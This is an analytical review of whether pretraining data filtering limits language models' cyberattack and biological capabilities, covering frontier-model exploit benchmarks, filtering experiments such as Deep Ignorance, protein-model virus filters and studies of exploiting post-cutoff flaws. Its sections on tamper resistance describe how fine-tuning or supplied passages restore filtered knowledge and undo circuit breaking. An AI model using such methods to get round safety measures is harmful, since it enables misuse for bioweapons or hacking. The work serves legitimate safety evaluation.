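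*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post on the blog thezvi, concludes that Opus 4.7 has similar cyber skill to Opus 4.6, though its general capability is higher than Opus 4.6's and well below Mythos Preview's. The effort to limit its cyber skill did not make Opus 4.7 harmless. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), all of which became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to succeed on one of the hardest.

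### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5: leaving cyber tasks out

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from two later models, Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes whatever cyber skill it has to general improvement. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic was describing deliberate training and did not say that it removed security text from pretraining.

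Opus 5 is a useful case because its general ability was close to that of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and exceeded it on some tests. The table compares the two models' attack skill, with Opus 4.8 as the baseline. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's gain.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
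| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

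In OSS-Fuzz, a model must find a flaw in a fully patched open-source program, with no clue about where to look, and then exploit it as far as it can. CyScenarioBench consists of private attack scenarios that its makers wrote from scratch, so a model cannot have read the solutions.

The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is strong evidence that attack skill rises with general skill. Anthropic withheld cyber training from both models, yet the share of Firefox trials ending in an exploit rose from about one in eleven to more than half. However, the training data for Opus 5 included text generated by other models. If a stronger attacker such as Mythos Preview wrote some of it, Opus 5 could have learned attack techniques from that text. Anthropic does not identify those models, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

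The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents it as deliberate, the result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes the avoided training as only part of the reason, which fits Anthropic's own record better. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no explicit cyber training either, yet it produced a working exploit in 72 percent of the Firefox trials, against 52 percent for Opus 5. Something other than explicit cyber training must therefore account for at least that difference. Mythos Preview's greater size could explain it, or security tasks that slipped into its training and that Anthropic later screened out.

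Near-equal finding and weaker exploiting could also arise without withheld training. Opus 4.6 had the same profile. A month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic described it as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Models may learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them. The two models may also have nearly tied on OSS-Fuzz because both had found most of the flaws there, in which case the test can't show which is better at finding them.

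AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended company networks. It completed one 32-step attack, called The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. Such attacks require less exploit writing, the skill at which Opus 5 lagged.

The lag in exploit writing did not last long. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an updated Mythos 5.1 was still well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 came only two months after Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it, dated 22 September, reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The card's summary does not state whether Anthropic again kept cyber tasks out of training, so the gap may have closed through general improvement alone or with the help of added cyber training.

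### Kimi K3: strong in general, weak at exploits

Kimi K3 looks like a counterexample to the idea that attack skill follows from general skill. It was near the frontier on general benchmarks when Moonshot released it in July 2026, but UK AISI / CAISI found its attack skill well behind that of the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit of each of 41 flaws in V8, K3 scored 32 percent. It never reached the last step, arbitrary code execution, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading models to step 28.5.

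Refusals do not explain the difference, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Chance does not explain it either, since a model that fails on all 41 flaws is very unlikely to have a true success rate above about 10 percent. The evidence is narrow, though, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber skill is based on ExploitBench alone.

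One proposed explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers block many requests for exploits or pass them to a weaker model. CyberScoop discusses Claude Fable 5 (the public counterpart of Mythos 5), whose answers on cybersecurity may come from Opus 4.8. A developer that trained on such outputs would get excellent examples of coding and reasoning but few good examples of attacks, and its model would turn out much like K3.

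The joint evaluation contains no evidence on whether Moonshot did this, but the idea could be tested. American models answer many defensive security questions freely, so a model distilled from them should do well on those questions and poorly only where those models withheld answers. A model that was weak for some other reason, such as too little practice at long tasks, should also do poorly on long defensive tasks.

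K3's result may not need a special explanation. On the same benchmark, Anthropic reports scores of 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 40 percent for Opus 4.8, 70 percent for Opus 5 and 78 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic used longer time limits and prompted models that stopped early to continue, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the institutes'. Even so, K3 seems to have been about level with Sonnet 5 and not far below Opus 4.8. Both are capable general models from Anthropic, which had no need to copy a competitor's answers, and together they produced two complete exploits.

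The choice of comparison also widened K3's apparent lag. The institutes compared it with the *most cyber-capable* American models, which is right for judging danger. But models picked for their attack skill will usually beat another model by more on attacks than on general tests. Comparing K3 with models that match it on general benchmarks, whatever their cyber scores, would show whether it was unusually weak at attacks for its general ability.

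Public benchmarks may also have made K3 look more capable than it was. They contain many short tasks, where a slightly higher error rate barely lowers the score, but the errors add up over the many steps of an exploit. Later training seems to have supplied much of what K3 lacked, since K3.1 Pro, built on the same base, did far better on Moonshot's exploit test even with security data removed.

### How far the skills can separate, and why these comparisons do not isolate data

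A model's attack skill can lag well behind its general skill for a time. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on general work but produced exploits in 52 percent of the Firefox trials, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5. K3 was further behind its rivals, producing no complete exploits on a test where they succeeded about half the time. In both cases the gap was widest at the final stage, turning a flaw into a working attack, and the developer's next release largely closed it within two or three months. No model in this group combined frontier-level general ability with lasting weakness at attacks.

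It is tempting to read such gaps as the effect of training data, particularly where a developer says it withheld some. A simple formula shows the difficulty. Suppose a model's exploit score depends on its general skill, on how many exploit examples it has seen, and on everything else, such as its size and the length of its RL training. The difference between two models is then roughly

difference in score = a × (difference in general skill) + b × (difference in exploit examples) + c × (difference in everything else).

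The effect of filtering is b. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 makes the first term small, provided that general benchmarks measure general skill well. That leaves two unknown terms and only one measurement, the 36-point gap on the Firefox test. Either a large effect of data with no effect of size, or the reverse, would produce that gap. Between K3 and the American models, all three differences are unknown.

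Adding more models to the comparison may help only a little. Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus models, which are probably smaller than the Mythos models with the strongest attack skill. Because Anthropic's models with less cyber training also tend to be smaller, the effects of training and size would be hard to separate statistically.

The formula is also too simple, because the value of exploit examples probably depends on general skill. A weak model may fail to complete an exploit even after reading about many, and a very strong one may hardly need examples, so they would matter most for models in between. A filter that made no difference to K3 might have made a large difference to Opus 5, and a result from Opus 5 might be weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

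To isolate b, a developer has to train the same model twice and change only the data. This is expensive for frontier models, because pretraining alone takes an enormous amount of computing power. Moonshot's comparison covered only the later stages of training. Researchers working with much smaller models can repeat the whole process from the start.

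## Filtering experiments in biology and medicine

Most published experiments that retrain a model from scratch on filtered data concern biology and medicine, partly because developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of data filtering's good reputation comes from these experiments.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that their keyword list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the pretraining data the same way, but in mid-training they kept flagged documents that a classifier rated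 harmless, so they removed only 4.96 percent of the documents at that stage. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that experts wrote about knowledge close to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent, which is weak evidence of knowledge because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. For the other, called a cloze test, they hid the choices, measured the probability the model assigned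 to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze test. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

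In a side experiment, the researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and added the results to the mid-training data, hoping the filtered models would learn false facts rather than simply lack the true ones. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False biology cannot teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions. Some of the gain a model shows after further training on biology may therefore not reflect new knowledge.

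### Tamper resistance

Developers who release open weights also have to consider that someone may train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker doing this by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this training far better than circuit breaking did. Earlier safeguards like circuit breaking had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

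In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Casper and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount and that anyone able to run the first hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. In a later study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing how much training it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50.

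The better argument for the durability of filtering is that the data needed to undo it may be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP question sets and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. If so, an attacker may have to spend more on training material than on computing power, though nobody has established how good the material has to be.

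### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering offered no protection once the models were given the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that would be easy to answer with the abstract and hard for a non-expert to answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they had learned to read and reason about a passage from the rest of their training.

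Circuit breaking did help when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because it disrupts how a model handles the topic. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

The researchers add that the model's help may be worth little, because a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could simply read it. This is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is weaker for material that is long and hard to use, such as a large program's source code, because most of the work comes after someone has found the material.

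### Anthropic's 33 percent

Chen and colleagues report a much smaller effect. Their two-step filter failed, as described in the first section, but a simpler filter that used only a small fine-tuned classifier did better. Models trained on data from the simpler filter correctly answered 30.8 percent of the WMDP questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 33.7 percent for models trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9 percent of its original value.

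The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing:

share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

So the filtered model kept two thirds of the margin over chance, which is the right quantity to compare when measuring knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), which gives *k* ≈ 11.6 percent without the filter and 7.7 percent with it. Real models also make informed guesses, but the calculation shows that the model knew little even without the filter.

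The small margin also makes the 33 percent imprecise. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If those are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent.

The two studies also differed in how strictly they filtered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Anthropic looked for a threshold that would not harm the model's other abilities, and found no significant loss in natural science, code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge at the one it chose. A stricter threshold might have removed more. Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning or in-context information would restore what the model had lost.

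### Filtering tokens, and what "7000 times" means

Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. Their document filter discarded a lot of non-medical text, because only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. It also missed many medical sentences in documents that were mostly about something else.

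Models can learn from stray sentences in otherwise unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filter individual tokens within a document. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

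For the largest models, replacing the tokens produced a "compute slowdown" of more than 7000 times on medical text. Filtering whole documents produced one of about 30 times. To calculate the slowdown, the researchers:

1. train a model on filtered data with a certain amount of computing power, *C*<sub>filtered</sub>, and measure its loss (its average error in predicting text) on medical papers;
2. use a series of unfiltered models to work out how much computing power, *C*<sub>unfiltered</sub>, gives the same loss;
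3. divide the first amount by the second.

A slowdown of 7000 means that an unfiltered model could predict medical papers just as well using 1/7000 of the filtered model's training compute. It does not mean that the filtered model is 7000 times worse at medicine, or that restoring the knowledge takes 7000 times the effort.

The number is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For the unfiltered models, loss is roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is a small number. From this it follows that

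slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)<sup>1/α</sup>,

where both losses are for models trained with the same compute. Take an invented value of 0.05 for α. A slowdown of 30 then corresponds to a loss about 19 percent higher, and a slowdown of 7000 to a loss about 56 percent higher. The second is a big difference in prediction error, but nobody would describe it as a factor of thousands.

The exact figure is also somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models the researchers trained. They sized each model's training budget to suit its number of parameters, so compute should grow roughly with the square of the parameter count. Their largest model would then have used about 900 times the compute of the smallest, and an unfiltered model with 1/7000 of the largest budget would be smaller than any in the series.

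The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded their answers to common health questions, they were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked to tell a cold from Covid, another described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, apparently using the everyday meaning of the word. Filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

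Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. As models grow, unfiltered ones improve faster on medical text than filtered ones, so the gap between them widens. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in frontier models, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in context.

The experiments also showed that filtering has to start early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting to filter 40 percent of the way through training made the slowdown roughly ten times smaller than filtering from the beginning. This is relevant to Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot apparently filtered data only in the stages after pretraining.

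Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage in tamper resistance for ordinary document filters than O'Brien and colleagues did. They compared filtering with a method that tries to erase medical knowledge from a finished model, and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. For their largest models, catching up took 13 times as much text after token replacement as after erasure, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The two papers compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently, so their results don't strictly conflict. Still, evidently not every document filter provides an advantage of more than ten times over other safeguards.

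### Confining a topic to removable parameters

All of these filters depend on labels, which are never perfect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the unwanted text and controlling which parameters store what the model learns from it. They reserved some parameters for the unwanted topic. When the model trains on an example labelled as that topic, only the reserved parameters change. After training, the developer removes those parameters, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the topic.

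Researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and confined what it learned about biology to parameters that could be removed. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without the articles classified as biology and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first kind of filter leaves in a lot of biology that appears in articles on neighbouring subjects, and the second removes that biology but also harmless knowledge. Confining biology to removable parameters gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter.

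Reserving parameters for biology has its main advantage over filtering when the labels contain mistakes. A filter lets an unlabelled biology article through, and the whole network learns from it. With reserved parameters, such an article still mostly changed those parameters, presumably because they already handled biology and could most easily store more of it. Roland and colleagues later found a similar advantage when half of their data had no labels.

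A developer can also get two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. For software, this would produce the matched pair that comparisons of frontier models lack. But skills used for both repair and attack are as hard to separate with this method as with filtering.

### Protein models: a selective effect that did not last

Much of the concern about biology involves models that read protein sequences instead of ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Several developers already leave viruses out of these models' training data. Maiwald and colleagues, including several AISI researchers, tested how well this works.

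The models used a standard design called ESM-2 and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The complete dataset had about 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the total. A wider filter removed all viral proteins, or 0.88 percent. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, for a total of 4.8 percent.

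The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins. The middle column gives the increase in prediction error in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The last column covers a more practical task, predicting how mutations change a viral protein's function. It gives the change in the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements.

| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation on viral mutations |
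|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

With an added error of 0.173 nats, the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16 percent less probability than the unfiltered model does. On mutations, the change is statistically clear only for the two largest models. Error on non-viral proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats, so the filter was highly selective.

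As in the medical experiments, the effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it rose by almost exactly the same amount for both.

The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77 percent of the added error in the largest model, counting only families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models had been better at this family than at any other. The filter made almost no difference to the 650-million-parameter model's performance on influenza A. More generally, performance tended to fall most where the unfiltered model had been strongest. A modest average effect can therefore mean either that a filter works poorly or that the unfiltered model had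 learned little.

The protection did not last when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. Average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most expensive to retrain, using computing time worth $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size because larger models learned faster but had more performance to regain. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

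This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, and the length of the attack can't fully explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues used additional text equal to about 0.06 percent of the original training data, while the protein models trained on up to 0.42 percent, but the 650-million-parameter protein model recovered on human-infecting viruses within the first 0.04 percent.

The fine-tuning material probably mattered more. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the sequences that the filter had removed, and tested the models on more proteins of the same kind. An attacker could do the same, because most of these sequences are public. The biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* may not have contained many of the facts needed to answer the questions. How long a filter's effect lasts seems to depend heavily on how easily someone can obtain the data it removed.

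Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. According to Scale AI, its joint study with Princeton University and others found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, and that common techniques can recover it. There is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much harmful knowledge the filter removed.

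### Could the models predict a withheld family from its relatives?

A virus family missing from the training data is the closest biological equivalent to unfamiliar software. The model has still learned the general rules of proteins and was trained on other viruses, much as a coding model has learned programming and was trained on other programs. If this general knowledge were enough, removing one family should only slightly reduce the model's performance on it, as long as related viruses remain in the data.

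Maiwald and colleagues' narrower filters removed some virus families from the training data but left many other viruses in. In the 650-million-parameter models, predictions got worse mainly for the removed families and hardly changed for the others. These models did not readily make up for a missing family with data from the rest.

The related proteins that the narrowest filter left in place did help somewhat. On proteins from human-infecting viruses, the widest filter raised the model's error by about 0.1 nats more than the narrowest. The paper's other figures suggest that the widest filter raised it by around 0.4 nats in total, so the related proteins made up for roughly a quarter of what the model would otherwise have lost.

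A second experiment had more mixed results. The researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Adding some viral measurements to the fine-tuning data closed 82 percent. On a separate set of viral tests with no close match in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning closed 33 percent of the gap without viral measurements and 51 percent with them.

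Practicing a task, even on harmless material, can therefore improve a model's results on targets that were filtered out of its training data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, but Wikipedia text gives no practice at the task. Training on ordinary bug fixing resembles the protein case more than the Wikipedia case, because the model practices many of the skills that an attack requires.

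However, the unfiltered model also improved when it received the same non-viral practice. The filtered model was 0.116 behind before the practice and 0.091 behind after both models had received it, so the practice removed only about a fifth of the difference caused by the missing data.

These results give limited support to the view that models need close examples to attack software. The protein filter removed information about the targets, so it tested how models handle unfamiliar ones. A filter for exploit examples removes methods of attack and leaves most information about the targets in place. In the two-by-two test from the first section, withholding a virus family corresponds to moving from seen to unseen software. The results show that this move can reduce performance even when related material remains in the training data, but not whether removing attack methods would reduce performance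 more on unseen software than on seen software. The protein models also had to answer from the sequence alone, with no equivalent of a software manual. The researchers used a single architecture and trained each model only once.

### What carries over to software

The finding most likely to carry over to software is that filtering can be selective. In all of these experiments, removing a well-defined body of knowledge did little harm to knowledge of related subjects, even ones as close as medicine and biology. Filtering could probably keep a model from learning particular exploits, the names of attack tools and the details of past break-ins, since these are also facts found in a limited set of documents.

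It is much less certain that filtering could remove the ability to write a new exploit, because none of these experiments tested anything similar. WMDP-Bio and the medical exams test factual knowledge, and the loss figures measure how well a model predicts text. Rathi and Radford say that their classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, while a perfect filter would find the tokens that improve a capability. In hacking, these two sets of tokens could be very different. A tutorial on finding memory errors may contain nothing that a classifier would recognise as an attack, yet teach much of what an attacker needs.

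The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the medical study and the protein study were also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. None of the experiments had a model work on a problem for hours with tools. A model that confuses a cold with cold weather cannot work out medicine from its knowledge of biology. A frontier model might infer more of what was removed. Other experiments test how well models can infer withheld facts from the rest of their training data.

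The experiment with the abstracts is some evidence against filtering, because an attacker can usually give a model a great deal of information about open-source software in context. But it probably overstates how much ability source code alone would restore. The abstracts contained the answers, whereas source code contains the flaw without showing where it is or how to exploit it, and deriving an answer is much harder than reading one. A published account of an attack on a similar program would be closer to the abstracts.

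Filtering will probably be less durable for software than for biology. The best reason to expect a biological filter to last was that good material is hard to collect. Exploit examples are easier to find, as the large *RedSage* collection of security material shows. They are more like the protein sequences, which are mostly public, than like expert knowledge of biological weapons.

The greatest difference between biology and software attacks is that a computer can check an exploit immediately. A model that gives a wrong answer about a virus normally gets no feedback, and testing the answer would require a laboratory. An agent attacking a program can run its exploit, see that the program crashed in the wrong place, and try again within seconds. Each failure also provides information about the target that was never in the agent's training data.

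Retries can offset much of a filter's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the attempts are independent, the unfiltered model has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and the filtered model has a 64 percent chance. With 200 attempts, the filtered model's chance rises to 98 percent. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer attempts. But if the filter has removed an idea that the model cannot work out for itself, the chance of success is zero however often the model tries.

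## New flaws and new code: what models do without a prior example

An unfiltered model's training data describes many attacks, but not flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. If the model can still attack such a flaw, it isn't repeating a memorized exploit. Testing this is much cheaper than training a filtered model, and researchers have done it several times since 2024. All of these studies fall in the top row of the two-by-two test, where the developer kept the exploit examples. They can show how much worse a model does when the exploit for one particular flaw is missing from its training data, but not how much its success depends on the other attacks in that data.

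### GPT-4 with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built a simple agent around OpenAI's GPT-4 and had it attack 15 real flaws, mostly in web applications, in an isolated environment. When the agent could read the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 percent, in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 40 percent. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15.

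Fang and colleagues called it fortunate that the agent needed the description, and concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. If they were right, GPT-4 could exploit flaws that someone else had found and explained, but software whose flaws nobody had described was still fairly safe from it.

The details fit that reading less well. Without descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If a description did no more than point to the flaw, the agent should have exploited about four of the five. The descriptions must also have helped with the attack itself, unless the agent had only a vague idea of what it had found. The agent's design also contributed to the failures. It typically settled on one type of attack, such as database injection, and never went back to try another. Its code was only 91 lines long, and Fang and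 colleagues expected better planning to help.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff in November 2023. The agent exploited nine of these and all four of the older ones, but there are too few cases for the difference to be meaningful. GPT-4 could not have memorised attacks on the eleven newer flaws, but the agent could search the web, where the flaws were already public, so it may have looked up part of the answer.

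### CyberGym: before and after the cutoff

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.7 scored no better than its predecessor, provides a much larger comparison. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all involving unsafe use of memory in C or C++ code. In the main version of the task, an agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program before the official fix but not after it.

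The researchers split the flaws by whether they became public before or after each model's cutoff. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the later flaws each model would have solved at the success rate it had on the earlier ones.

| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | Expected after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 10.5 |
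| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 3.4 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the later flaws. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse, but chance could explain the difference. Together the models solved 32 of the later tasks, compared with the 36 or 37 expected from their success rates on the earlier flaws. The inputs that trigger the later flaws were about as long as those for the earlier ones, so the later flaws were probably not easier.

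This is good evidence that the models were not relying on memorised answers, but it doesn't show that memory made no difference. The later groups are small enough that a real fall of a third would be hard to rule out. Also, although the flaws were new to the models, the software was familiar. The projects include OpenSSL and FFmpeg, whose code all these models had presumably read.

The scoring rule can also make mistakes. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may not have triggered the intended flaw even if the crash disappears after the fix. This matters for the before-and-after comparison only if such mistakes are more common for flaws from one period than the other, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

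GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym fell from about 9.4 percent to 3.5 percent when it had only the source code and no description of the flaw. This drop is large, but far smaller than the one in the 2024 study. Of the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, it reproduced five (also 3.5 percent) with no description of them in its training data or the task.

Wang and colleagues then ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects to look for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days, and GPT-5 with more reasoning found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 had also found. Agents trying to reproduce old flaws found nine more by accident, when they crashed the program in a different way. Those nine had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The models may well have read the faulty code in training, but nobody had publicly identified it as faulty.

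One result from CyberGym suggests that attack skill doesn't simply follow from coding skill. Three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to fix ordinary software bugs, solved at most 2 percent of the tasks. But these models were small, and narrow fine-tuning may have made them worse at unfamiliar work.

### Flaws written for a contest

A cutoff date shows only when a flaw became public. People may have discussed it earlier, or a related project may have contained the same mistake. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by having the organisers write new flaws and plant them in real programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review. Systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on programs such as Wireshark, which analyses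 network traffic. The scored tasks contained 63 flaws, most of them handmade. The systems scored points for triggering a flaw and more for fixing it, but none for building an exploit.

Zhang and colleagues triggered 34 of the contest's 63 flaws without a language model, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C. They did this using only fuzzing, an older technique in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of varied inputs until something breaks.

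The other 29 are more informative. The teams' systems triggered 22 of them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the language models. The models worked out complicated file formats from the source code and satisfied conditions that random inputs almost never meet, such as a particular text encoding. But in 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers supplied a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. Four teams also gave their agents written guidance on particular classes of flaw, which a filter on training data could not have kept out.

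Among the tests of unseen flaws, the contest was the best protected against memorised answers, because no descriptions of the planted flaws existed. But the programs were well known, and the organisers modelled most of the flaws on real past ones. At least three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a convention from practice hacking tasks.

The systems did worst on long chains of exact steps. Two flaws in the curl library required an input that would survive several encryption or encoding steps, and no system triggered either. Zhang and colleagues think that errors accumulated over these steps and that tools for checking each one could help. More exploit examples might not fix this weakness in careful execution.

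The teams also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted for the contest, spread across ten projects, although fuzzing probably found some of them.

### SEC-bench Pro and answers from the internet

Creating flaws by hand takes a lot of work. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions this limitation for several benchmarks, including ZeroDayBench, which tests defensive agents on unseen flaws that people built by hand from real disclosed ones. SEC-bench Pro uses coding agents to turn public reports into tasks. It covers 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox.

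An agent receives the source code, the names of the files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of crash to produce. It has 90 minutes to work out what is wrong and trigger the flaw, without fuzzing. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on 58 percent of the flaws. It did much better on the kernel (77 percent) than on the JavaScript engines V8 (48 percent) and SpiderMonkey (44 percent). Lee and colleagues think this is because a program can call the kernel directly, while an attacker has to steer a JavaScript engine into an unusual internal state to reach a flaw.

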